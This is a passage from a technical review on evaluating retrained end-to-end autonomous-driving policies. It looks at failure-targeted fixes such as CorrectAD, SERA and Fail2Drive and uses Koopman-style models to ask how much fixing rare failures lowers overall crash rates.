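| Existing scenes, chosen by failure analysis | 1.03 m | 0.29% |
| Generated scenes, based on failure analysis | 0.98 m | 0.19% |

Repeating random scenes made the policy slightly worse, so further training alone does not explain the gain. Retrieval and untargeted generation changed little, and only the combination of generation and failure analysis had a large effect. Video quality also mattered, with collision rates of 0.23% and 0.27% when two other generators replaced DriveSora. However, the original policy failed in only 22 validation cases, so the smaller differences in the table may reflect just one or two cases.

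An appendix tracks these 22 cases through three rounds of correction. It shows how many failures remained and how many new ones appeared, so readers can calculate how many were corrected.

| Round | Failures before | Corrected | New | Failures after | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 4 | 1 | 19 | 0.26% |
| 2 | 19 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 0.22% |
| 3 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 0.19% |

The headline figure of 62.5% appears to be a mistake. In the third round, 62.5% of failures (10 of 16) remained uncorrected, and the system corrected the other 37.5%. Over all three rounds, the system corrected 16 failures and 8 new ones appeared, so the total fell by 8, or 36%, close to the reduction in the collision rate.

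The number of failures fell by three in each of the first two rounds and by two in the third, while the number of new failures rose. Three rounds with such small counts don't establish a trend. A failure counts as new if the policy handled that case in the previous round, so some of the later new failures may be original ones that came back. Few other teams could provide even these counts, because post-training data are still mostly used as a fixed set for a single stage, according to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

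The method, as defined, uses failures from the training set to guide generation, while the counts above come from the validation set, so the corrections were not simply memorised answers. But Ma and colleagues didn't build a separate set of scenes around each corrected failure, so it is unclear how far each correction extended to similar scenes. They also don't count new failures on the in-house dataset, so the net effect of correcting 49.8% of failures there is unknown.

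Almost all testing was open-loop. The paper reports a rise from 83.8 to 84.7 on NAVSIM, which it calls a closed-loop benchmark. But NAVSIM scores one short planned path at a time, and other road users do not react to that path. The closed-loop evidence for the in-house policy is two illustrated examples.

### Failures corrected and net improvement

A high share of corrected failures can go with a small net gain because a policy usually passes far more test scenes than it fails. Suppose it fails in $F$ scenes and passes $P$. If a fix corrects a share $c$ of the failures and breaks a share $b$ of the passes, the number of failures falls by

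$$cF - bP.$$

The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. The policy fails in 100 of 1,000 scenes, and the fix corrects 60% of those failures but causes new failures in 5% of the scenes the policy had passed.

| Illustration | Old version failed | Old version passed | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version fails | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| New version passes | 60 | 855 | 915 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

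The fix corrected 60 of 100 failures but caused 45 new ones, so the total fell only to 85. If it had broken 6.7% of the scenes the policy previously passed, there would have been no gain. For a better policy with only 10 failures in 1,000 scenes, breaking just 0.6% of the passes would cancel out a fix that corrected 60% of the failures.

CorrectAD's third round fits this pattern. If each failure corresponds to one of the 150 validation scenes, the policy passed 134 scenes before that round and failed 4 of those (3%) after it. The round also fixed six earlier failures, so the four new ones offset two thirds of that gain.

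The share of corrected failures should also be compared with the share that ordinary retraining corrects, because retraining turns some failures into passes by chance, just as it causes negative flips. A test run only on previous failures will count these chance passes as corrections. Ma and colleagues trained a suitable control policy on repeated random scenes, but they report only its average scores, not how many of the 22 failures it corrected.

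Retesting a driving network on ordinary scenes can miss a drop in performance in rare ones. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* found that RecogDrive, a policy built on a vision-language model, overlooked obstacles in unusual scenes. The paper attributed this to forgetting during fine-tuning.

### Choosing existing scenes with SERA

SERA, the system that Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025) present in *From Failures to Fixes*, selects recorded clips for further training instead of generating new video. The policy drives a set of routes in the CARLA simulator, which produces a log of events such as running a red light or leaving the route. A language model summarises the failures in this log and searches a bank of 1,000 recorded clips for those whose written descriptions match. It then reviews its selection, replaces redundant clips and adds clips for failures it missed. The policy trains briefly on the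 selected clips.

They tested this on the 220 short routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark. The table shows the share of routes each policy completed without a critical infraction.

| Policy | Before fine-tuning | Random clips | First selection | Reviewed selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 8.12% | 6.85% | 7.52% | 9.58% |
| VAD | 8.51% | 7.10% | 7.90% | 9.89% |
| TCP | 22.34% | 20.00% | 21.20% | 23.92% |

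Fine-tuning on random clips made all three policies worse. Clips that matched the failures did less damage, but the policies still drove worse than before. Only the reviewed selection produced a gain, of roughly three routes out of 220. This comparison supports the review step, as Xia and colleagues argue, but it also shows that a well-targeted fix can still make driving worse overall.

A gain of three routes is small for closed-loop driving, where results often vary between runs, and the paper reports only one result per policy. UniAD's scores rose in all five driving abilities that the benchmark measures, including emergency braking, which rose from 20.0% to 23.3%. A large loss in any one ability is therefore unlikely, but the new version may still have failed some routes that the old one completed, and the paper does not count these.

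The failures that guided the selection of clips also appear to come from the same 220 routes as the final closed-loop test. The policies trained on clips from a separate dataset, but those routes influenced which clips were chosen, so the routes are not held-out scenarios.

### Fewer catastrophic plans with DriveSafer

In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) focused on a policy's worst plans rather than its average quality. They started with DiffusionDrive, which takes a few typical paths and adjusts them to the scene. Its average NAVSIM score was 88.1 out of 100, but it scored zero in 653 of 12,146 test scenes. They treated a zero as a catastrophic failure because it means the planned path hits another road user, leaves the drivable area or goes in the wrong direction.

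Their fix has two parts, neither of which uses new scenes. Training adds penalties for leaving the drivable area, coming too close to other road users and moving abruptly. When the policy is driving, the system produces several variants of the policy's preferred plan, for instance by changing the speed or heading by 5%. It checks these and the second- and third-ranked plans against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, then chooses the safest.

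The number of zero scores fell by 48%, from 653 to 340, and the average score rose to 90.3. Nearly all of the reduction came from plans that left the drivable area, which fell from 448 to 154. Zeros from other causes fell only from 205 to 186, and the collision score barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3. The fix therefore worked much better for a requirement that software can check on a map than for those that depend on predicting what other people will do.

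This is good evidence for adding a checking layer, provided the car has an accurate map and can locate itself within the lane. It is weak evidence about retraining because Sural and Rajkumar do not test the penalties and the run-time check separately. The benchmark, like the fix, checks plans against the drivable area, so the largest gain is on the measure the fix was designed to satisfy.

The paper describes 313 scenes in which the score rose from zero to a positive value, which exactly matches the drop in failures from 653 to 340. Either the new system failed in none of the roughly 11,500 scenes that the old one had handled, which would be remarkable, or 313 is the net change and more than 313 scenes were corrected. The paper does not count new failures separately.

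### Tests on new dangerous scenes

In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) reconstructed 53 ordinary nuScenes scenes in 3D. They then put another vehicle on a collision course with the car, or stopped it in the car's way, and calculated a path that would avoid it. This changes the traffic, which CorrectAD mostly leaves alone. They fine-tuned two policies on 100 of these dangerous scenes and 100 ordinary ones, then tested them on 20 held-out dangerous scenes built from other recordings.

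UniAD, the policy behind CorrectAD's best result, improved much more in open-loop tests than in closed-loop driving. In the 20 new scenes, its open-loop path error after three seconds fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres and its collision rate from 9.6% to 3.6%. In NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop simulator that stages potential collisions, its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. It hit stationary vehicles less often, but its frontal collision rate rose from 90.2% to 94.0% and its side collision rate from 76.8% to 78.4%. An open-loop gain like CorrectAD's is therefore weak evidence that a policy will crash less when it drives.

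The other policy, SparseDrive, had the opposite result. Its path error in the new scenes rose, but its NeuroNCAP collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. This improvement may be somewhat overstated, because Theocharous and colleagues chose the version that did best in closed-loop testing. The fix also worsened ordinary driving, where path error after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres and the collision rate from 0.23% to 0.34%.

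Policies may also fail in such different ways that no single set of scenes helps them all. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) searched for traffic movements that would make a particular policy crash. To avoid rendering video for every attempt, they used a copy of the policy's planner that receives road users' positions directly. They discarded scenes with no safe escape, rendered 50 of the rest as video and trained the policy to take the escape path.

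| NeuroNCAP collision rate | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| 50 scripted dangerous scenes | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| 50 scenes generated against the other policy | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| 50 scenes generated against the same policy | 12.2% | 19.2% |

These are averages over three training runs, apart from the first row. SparseDrive's starting rate is much lower than in *CriticalScenes*, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Collision rates in ordinary nuScenes driving stayed about the same. DiffusionDrive got only about a third of the benefit from scenes generated against SparseDrive. If a retrained version of a policy differs from its predecessor in a similar way, engineers may have to generate new scenes after every round.

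In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions before fine-tuning, the policy had detected the other vehicle but planned badly. Generating the same traffic in different weather or light would probably do little to prevent such failures. But NeuroNCAP stages collisions, so perception errors may cause a larger share of failures on ordinary roads.

A policy can also avoid more collisions by driving more cautiously everywhere. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested for this with pairs of scenes. In one scene of each pair, a vehicle cuts in or brakes in front of the car, and in the other, the same traffic carries on harmlessly. Their planner is not an end-to-end policy, because it receives the positions of road users instead of camera images, but the method would work for one. They kept the training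 and test scenes separate and tested in closed loop.

| Data added to the old training data | Failures in dangerous scenes | Failures in harmless versions | Distance travelled in harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 5.4% | – |
| Harmless scenes only | 40.5% | 4.9% | +1.3 points |
| Dangerous scenes | 34.0% | 3.3% | −1.1 points |
| Dangerous scenes, longer following distance | 26.7% | 1.8% | −3.7 points |

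The last column shows the change in distance travelled, as a percentage of the recorded human driver's distance, relative to the planner with no added data. The first row probably exaggerates how often that planner fails, since Zeng and colleagues selected many of the dangerous scenes because it had failed or nearly failed in them. The other rows don't have this problem. The last two rows used essentially the same dangerous movements, but in the final row the planner learned to copy a path that stayed at least 1.5 seconds behind the other vehicle. This change reduced failures far more than adding the dangerous scenes had. It caused no new crashes in the harmless versions of the scenes, but the car covered less distance in them, even though nothing had cut in or braked.

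## Testing policies on altered versions of familiar scenes

Zeng and colleagues changed the behaviour of one vehicle and kept the rest of the scene the same, so they could trace a difference in driving to that change. Comparing a policy's driving in the original and altered scenes can also show whether it has learned to avoid a whole class of failures or only the examples it trained on. Ordinary benchmark scores usually can't show this, because the benchmarks test the same kinds of scenes that the policy trained on.

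### What a high Bench2Drive score leaves open

CARLA comes with a library of scripted traffic scenarios, such as a parked car's door opening into the lane, a construction site blocking the way, or a driver running a red light. Bench2Drive, the standard closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, has 220 routes, each about 150 metres long and built around one scenario. The routes are spread across all the simulator's towns and cover 44 types of scenario, with an average of five routes per type. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The success rate is the share of routes completed with no infractions other than driving too slowly.

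Scores have risen quickly. SimLingo, a strong 2025 policy, has a driving score of 85.1 out of 100 and a success rate of 67.3%. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 97.7 and 92.7% by combining a frozen driving network with coded driving skills. *MOVER* (2026) reports 96.6 and 90.0% for a learned planner in one run. PDM-Lite, the rule-based program whose driving many of these policies copy, scores 97.0 and 92.3%, but it can read the exact position of every road user from the simulator.

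*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) calls Bench2Drive a "training" benchmark because the policies have already seen the test towns. They have usually seen the scenario types too. If every construction site in the training and test scenes has a warning sign, a policy that changes lanes for the sign scores as well as one that changes lanes for the obstacle, but the policy that relies on the sign will drive into a site without one. A high score therefore shows that failures are rare in the cases the training data cover, but it is weak evidence about slightly altered versions of those cases.

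Testing on new routes with the same scenario types helps only a little. Huang and colleagues tested three policies on a new version of Bench2Drive with 220 different routes and the same 44 types. The success rates of SimLingo and TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, rose by about 3 percentage points. AutoMoT's fell from 75.5% to 66.4%, which could mean that it suited the old routes particularly well. But *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a published rate of 70.0% for AutoMoT on the old routes, so luck may explain part of the fall. A single run on 220 routes gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. *TrajWAM* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 69 to 81% for a policy that passed 166 of 220 routes.

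A closed-loop score may not measure the policy's own steering. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the policy's plan. When they prevented this, UniAD's driving score on a ten-route subset fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant speed and steered towards the route points scored 48.6. Steering towards route points can't account for scores above 90, but it is a reason to check the controller before crediting the network with a fix.

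### Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 200 routes in 100 matched pairs. The routes in each pair have the same location, road layout, starting positions and traffic, but one is an ordinary CARLA route and the other introduces a single change from one of 17 new scenario classes. For example, an animal may cross the road instead of a pedestrian, or a parked car may stand at an unusual angle. The rules forbid training on the new scenarios.

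They tested seven learned policies, running each with three random seeds.

| Policy | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
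| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned policies' success rates fell by 22.8% on average, or about 15 percentage points. The expert, which Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended to handle the new scenes, shows that nearly all the altered routes are solvable. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop even though it receives exact object positions instead of camera images, so better perception alone would not eliminate the drop. In *PlanT 2.0* (2025), the same three researchers had already linked the model's errors to the small variety of obstacles in its training data and to the expert's rigid behaviour.

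The policies showed the kind of shortcut described above at construction sites. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine driving score and success rate into one figure out of 100. When they removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 and SimLingo from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when they kept the sign but removed the traffic cones. Retraining on sites without signs might therefore fix TransFuser++ and do nothing for PlanT 2.0. The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, so each of these figures probably comes from only a few routes.

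For the four strongest policies, the combined score fell by an average of 7% when they had to brake for something that looked unfamiliar, but by 34% when they had to steer round it. Steering round an obstacle requires the policy to recognise it, whereas the lane corrections that transferred well in Lao Siji did not require recognising obstacles.

The largest drop, 54%, came in scenes that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. At one such blockage, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed. All four policies' scores fell from about 100 to 0 when a wall stood across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The familiar versions of these routes have no obstacle, so the drop shows that the policies lacked an ability, not that an old failure had returned. Pairs with an altered construction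 site or parked car are better evidence of recurrence, because the familiar version tests whether the policy could handle the original.

Some errors were less serious than the scores suggest. When stickers or snow partly covered stop signs, SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%, but it still recognised the signs and stopped too far from the line. Other changes exposed needless reactions, such as PlanT 2.0 swerving round a mailbox that was not in its path.

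On-policy training by Zhong and colleagues narrowed SimLingo's gap between familiar and altered routes but did not close it. Huang and colleagues' coded skills also transferred well. A version developed without Fail2Drive raised AutoMoT's success rate, averaged over familiar and altered routes, from 64% to 82%, and a version revised using some Fail2Drive routes raised it to 89%. On the routes not used in the revision, the final system raised the driving score from 79 to 92. A likely reason is that the skill for passing obstacles calculates clearance from the obstacle's measured size, whatever its type. The driving network's weights never changed, so these results are evidence about fixes made outside the network, not about retraining.

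### Other towns, starting positions and real images

Results in unfamiliar towns vary widely. Three policies in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), trained in one CARLA town, succeeded on average in only 6 to 14% of tasks in four other towns. A laser-scanner policy in *CORAL* (2026) succeeded in at least 68% of drives in each of seven unfamiliar towns, but those drives had no other traffic.

Changes too small to create a new scene can also affect whether a policy passes. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets. In one simulator, it started each of 99 turns from eight slightly different positions, headings or speeds. Policies other than AutoVLA passed from some starts and failed from others on 23 to 41% of the turns, and AutoVLA did so on 69%. When the car was rotated by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction, policies failed between a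 fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when the rotation was in one direction. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. A single successful replay of an incident is therefore weak evidence that a policy can reliably handle even that incident.

To try to fix this sensitivity, they started with a version of openpilot's model that they had already trained on its own driving. They retrained it with added recordings in which the car had been pushed off its line in a turn, with steering back to the line as the correct action. The retrained policy recovered from 23 of 27 artificial deviations, compared with 14 for a control policy trained for equally long without the new data. But in turns driven without interference, the retrained policy did no better than the control in any of the three simulators, so the new data did not reduce the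 failures that had prompted the fix.

Paired tests can also use real images. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) removes pedestrians from real camera frames, uses a detector to check each edit, and compares how six released policies plan with and without the pedestrians. The comparison can show whether a policy responds to the person or to something else in the street, but only in open-loop testing.

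### LEAD and the expert that sees too much

Most of the fixes so far respond to particular failures. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) instead corrected a systematic fault in CARLA training data. The expert program has access to the position and speed of every road user, including those the policy's sensors cannot detect. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the policy has to learn to brake from images that don't show the pedestrian, so it may learn to brake for vans.

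Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert so that it ignores road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view and drives more slowly at night or in heavy rain. The *Supplementary Material for LEAD* adds that the expert stops for a moving pedestrian as soon as enough of them is visible, instead of calculating whether their paths will cross. When turning across traffic, the expert doubles the length, width and height of other vehicles in its collision checks, because the policy can't judge their speed precisely.

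They collected the same amount of data with the new expert on the same roads and trained the same network three times. They also made two changes to how the network uses the target points along its route. The first lets the network process the target point together with the rest of the scene, and the second supplies the previous, current and next points instead of only one.

| Version | Driving score, Longest6 v2 | Driving score, Bench2Drive |
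|---|---|---|
| Data from the old expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Data from the LEAD expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point considered with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Only the first step tests the data correction. That step raised the score by half on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 kilometres each, but by little more than a point on Bench2Drive. The two experts drive about equally well, so the gain came from demonstrations that were easier to learn from.

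The changes to the target points shifted failures slightly. Most kinds of infraction became rarer, but the car strayed from its route more often. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the car no longer used a helpful shortcut that Jaeger and colleagues had described, which was to steer sharply back towards the next target point after an error.

With more data, more sensors and a larger image network, the final policy scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive, with a success rate of 86.8%. The researchers also tested it on routes averaging 12 kilometres in Town13, which they had excluded from the training data. On a scale adjusted for distance, it scored 4.0 out of 100, compared with 2.1 for its predecessor and 58.5 for the old expert. When they included Town13 in the training data, the new policy scored 14.7. The long routes are hard even after training in the town, but unfamiliarity with it lowered the policy's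 score by almost three quarters.

Adding LEAD data slightly improved results on real-world datasets. Scores rose from 85.4 to 86.4 on the first version of NAVSIM, from 28.3 to 31.4 on the second, and from 7.51 to 7.76 out of 10 on Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset. But Nguyen and colleagues used only the labels for what was in the simulated images, not the expert's driving. The experiments therefore show that simulated images can help a network interpret real ones, but they don't test whether the corrected demonstrations transfer to real roads.

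Fail2Drive provides better evidence of transfer. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, BridgeDrive, a policy built on a LEAD-trained network, succeeded on 85% of the benchmark's routes, averaged over the familiar and altered halves. Even if it passed every familiar route, it must have passed at least 70% of the altered ones, more than any learned policy in the table above. BridgeDrive also uses radar and a different planner, so the corrected data may explain only part of its success.

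### A protocol for judging one fix

Suppose a policy drove into a construction site with no warning sign, and engineers have collected clips of similar sites. They can judge the fix as follows.

1. Before retraining, write down the requirement, here to stop for or steer round anything that blocks the lane. Decide which situations belong to the failure mode, then build the test scenes and keep them out of training.
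2. Starting from the old weights, train one version with the new clips and a control version for equally long with ordinary clips in their place. Repeat both with several random seeds.
3. Let the old version and all the new ones drive every test scene in closed loop, several times and from slightly different starting positions.
4. In each group of scenes, compare the fixed versions with the controls.

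| Group of test scenes | Example | What the engineers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Original incident | The same site, from eight starting positions | The fixed version passes reliably |
| Near neighbours | The same site at night, without cones or on another street | The gain is about as large |
| Distant neighbours | A fallen tree or a wall, in an unfamiliar town | The gain persists |
| Harmless partners | The same objects beside the lane | No new braking or swerving |
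| Unrelated scenes the old version passed | Merging, red lights, pedestrians | No more new failures than in the control |

For a group $g$ and $K$ pairs of training runs, the effect of the fix is

$$D_g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(S^{\text{fix}}_{k,g} - S^{\text{control}}_{k,g}\big),$$

where $S$ is the success rate. If $D_g$ is large for the original incident and shrinks towards zero among the neighbours while they still fail, the fix has left room for recurrence. A clearly negative $D_g$ in either of the last two groups is evidence of displacement.

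Three seeds are often too few to confirm a small gain. *MOVER* beat its closest control in all three pairs of training runs, by 0.6 points on average, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.5 to 1.7. If the spread between pairs stayed the same, ten pairs would reduce the margin of error from about 1.1 points to about 0.3.

Individual scenes also need repeated runs, since a single new failure may be chance. Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo repeatedly on each Bench2Drive route, with and without its written reasoning, and compared the results using statistical tests. The reasoning improved driving on 14.5% of routes and worsened it on 23.6%, which an average score would not show. Engineers can use the same method to separate real regressions from noise in the unrelated scenes.

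If engineers then use the failures they find to choose more training clips, they need new scenes to test the next version.

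## How much fixing known failures lowers the total failure rate

Even if every fix passed such tests, the car might be hardly any safer overall. If a few kinds of failure account for most of the total failure rate, engineers soon find them all, and fixing them lowers the rate a lot. But if the total is spread over very many rare kinds, each fix removes only a tiny share of it.

### Koopman's two systems

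In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, presented at a NASA workshop, Carnegie Mellon University engineer Philip Koopman (2018) compared two hypothetical systems that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Developers test both for a billion miles and fix whatever goes wrong.

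The 100-kind system encounters each kind of surprise about ten times, so with luck the developers fix them all. In the 100,000-kind system, only about 1% of the kinds appear. Fixing all of those perfectly raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

A billion miles of testing is about 25 round trips on every road in the world, by Koopman's estimate. He reached the billion-mile figure by assuming that critical mishaps happen every 100 million miles and that developers must drive three to ten times that far to validate the system. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, also from 2018, he warned that a heavy tail of surprises could make acceptable safety unreachable by a "simplistic drive/fail/fix" process. He presented the heavy tail as a hypothesis about real roads, with a question mark after the phrase on his slide.

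### The expected remaining rate

Koopman's result follows from a general formula. Suppose failures of kind $i$ occur at random, at an average rate of $\lambda_i$ per mile. Divide a test of $t$ miles into $n$ short stretches. The chance that kind $i$ occurs in any one stretch is about $\lambda_i t/n$, so the chance that it occurs in none is $(1-\lambda_i t/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-\lambda_i t}$ as the stretches get shorter.

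Now assume that engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time they see it, and that no fix affects anything else. After the test, kind $i$ still adds $\lambda_i$ to the failure rate if it never occurred, and adds nothing if it did. The expected remaining rate is therefore

$$R(t) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

After a billion miles, $\lambda_i t$ is 10 for each kind of failure in the 100-kind system, so $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%, of the original failure rate remains. In the 100,000-kind system, $\lambda_i t$ is 0.01, so about 99% remains.

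A real car probably has both common and rare failures. The last column below shows a hypothetical mixture in which 50 of the more common kinds of failure cause half the surprises and 50,000 of the rarer kinds cause the other half.

| Miles driven | Miles per surprise, 100 kinds | Miles per surprise, 100,000 kinds | Miles per surprise, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
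| 100 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million | 1.46 million |
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 1.01 million | 2.02 million |
| 10 billion | practically none left | 1.11 million | 2.21 million |

In the mixture, the distance between surprises doubles over the first billion miles, but the next nine billion add less than 10%. Someone who followed only the first few hundred million miles would see rapid progress and might expect it to continue. Nearly all the failures left at the end are rare because of the selection effect, not because any fix made them rare.

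The formula also gives a limit that holds whatever the individual rates are. The term $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ is largest when $\lambda = 1/t$, so each kind of failure can add at most $1/(et)$, or about $0.37/t$, to the expected remaining rate. After a billion miles of perfect fixes, a system with 100 kinds of failure should average at most one failure per 27 million miles. With 100,000 kinds, the limit is one per 27,000 miles, which is too high to show that the system is safe.

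### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Engineers don't know the rates $\lambda_i$ for a real car, or even how many kinds of failure it has. They can still estimate $R(t)$ from the number of kinds they have seen exactly once. I. J. Good published this method, the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

The chance that kind $i$ occurs exactly once in $t$ miles is $\lambda_i t\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$. If $n_1$ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once, its expected value is

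$$\mathbb{E}[n_1] = \sum_i \lambda_i t\, e^{-\lambda_i t} = t\,R(t),$$

so $n_1/t$ is an estimate of the rate of failures from kinds not yet seen. The intuition is that if most failures so far were the only ones of their kind, the next one will probably be new too.

In the system with 100,000 kinds of failure, engineers would expect to see about 990 kinds once and 5 kinds twice in a billion miles. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives 0.99 surprises per million miles, which matches the formula. In the system with 100 kinds, they would probably see no kind exactly once, so the estimate would be zero.

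Once engineers fix a failure in a fleet, its situation may come up again without causing another failure, so every kind of failure would appear to have occurred only once. To count the repeats, they would have to run the old version on the new recordings and see where it would have failed. They also have to decide which failures count as the same kind. If a school bus with faint lights is a separate kind from one with bright lights, $n_1$ goes up, and so does the estimate.

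The estimate applies only to driving like that in the test, so it could be far too low for a fleet that moves into a snowy city. It also counts a scratched bumper and a death equally. Engineers can correct for that by adding up the harm from the failures seen only once, instead of counting them, but one severe event can then make up most of the total.

Outsiders would struggle to make this calculation from crash reports. For *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to read the written accounts of 977 incidents to work out basic facts such as the type of crash. Companies had redacted something in nearly all of them.

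### What ordinary software showed earlier

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM applied a similar model to software, in which each defect causes problems at its own rate. He used it to work out when customers should install fixes for defects they had not yet encountered. Most of the benefit came from removing the relatively few defects that caused problems often, and users found these early in the life of the code.

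A defect that first shows up after hundreds of months of use probably causes failures very rarely, and the fix may introduce another error. Adams concluded that for most such defects, the typical user would do better to wait to install the fix until the problem occurred. Robotaxi passengers cannot choose to wait, because the operator installs each new version of the network across its fleet.

Engineers also predict how reliable a program will become by fitting curves, called software reliability growth models, to past failures. The US National Academies warned in 2015 that these models are of limited use for prediction at best, chiefly because fixes sometimes introduce new defects, which keeps reliability from improving steadily.

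Proving that very few failures remain is harder still. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement often quoted for civil aircraft, fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. If testers see no failures, they must run the system for about three times the target interval between failures to reach 95% confidence, because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. For this requirement, that is about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. The paper considers growth models, testing, models of a program's structure and good engineering practice, and concludes that even a combination of them could not demonstrate reliability at that level.

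The target for cars is less extreme. To show that critical mishaps happen less than once per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one. But that calculation assumes the car stays the same. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the experience gathered before it. Retraining a policy to fix one failure can change its behaviour in any situation, so the fix also weakens the evidence from all the miles driven before it.

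Repeating the same tests after a fix does not restore that evidence. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) apply the pesticide paradox, an older idea from software testing, to simulated driving. Developers who fix bugs until a system passes its tests have removed only the bugs those tests can find, and the remaining bugs may appear in situations that differ very slightly from the test cases.

### Fixes that generalise or cause new failures

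The assumption that each fix affects only one kind of failure fits hand-written exceptions better than retrained networks. In the system with 100,000 kinds of failure, engineers find about 1,000 kinds in a billion miles. If each fix also removed 50 unseen kinds, with no overlap between fixes, about 51,000 kinds would disappear and the total failure rate would fall by about half.

In practice, one fix would probably correct several kinds of failure. Suppose the kinds fall into groups of 51, and fixing one member of a group fixes the rest. Some groups would come up several times in the billion miles, but others would never come up and so would not be fixed, leaving 60% of the total failure rate.

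Fixes can also add failures. Suppose fixes don't generalise, and one in 100 creates a new failure that occurs once per billion miles. The 1,000 fixes would then create ten new failures, enough to cancel the whole gain. If one fix in ten created such a failure, the total failure rate would rise by about 9%.

| The 100,000-kind system after a billion miles | Share of original rate left | Miles per surprise |
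|---|---|---|
| Each fix removes only its own kind | 99% | 1.01 million |
| Each fix also removes 50 others, without overlap | 49% | 2.0 million |
| Each fix removes a whole group of 51 | 60% | 1.7 million |
| One fix in 100 adds a once-per-billion-mile failure | 100% | 1.0 million |
| One fix in ten adds such a failure | 109% | 0.92 million |

The same side effects would hardly matter in the 100-kind system. If one in ten of its 100 fixes added such a failure, the new failures would amount to only 1% of the original rate. For failures of equal harm, a fix lowers the expected total only if

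$$\lambda_i\,(1+g) > a,$$

where $g$ is the number of equally rare unseen kinds that it also removes and $a$ is the expected rate of the new failures that it causes. As engineers move on to rarer failures, $\lambda_i$ shrinks, but $a$ may not. Unless the fixes generalise more widely to compensate, there comes a point at which another round of retraining makes the car worse on average.

The value of $g$ can greatly change the result. If fixing one failure removed a group of 1,000 related kinds, the 100,000-kind system would have 100 groups, each causing a failure once per 100 million miles, which makes it equivalent to the 100-kind system. Koopman's two systems could therefore be two policies on the same roads, one of which generalises far better from each correction.

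The experiments described earlier suggest that group sizes vary widely. The policy that Zhong and colleagues corrected learned to stop for a vehicle blocking the road, but it usually did not stop for a wall. In CorrectAD's third round, new failures offset most of the gain. Neither result gives an average $g$ or $a$ for a policy in a commercial fleet.

### Crash rates in Waymo's fleet

Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving. Through June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that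 human drivers would have had.

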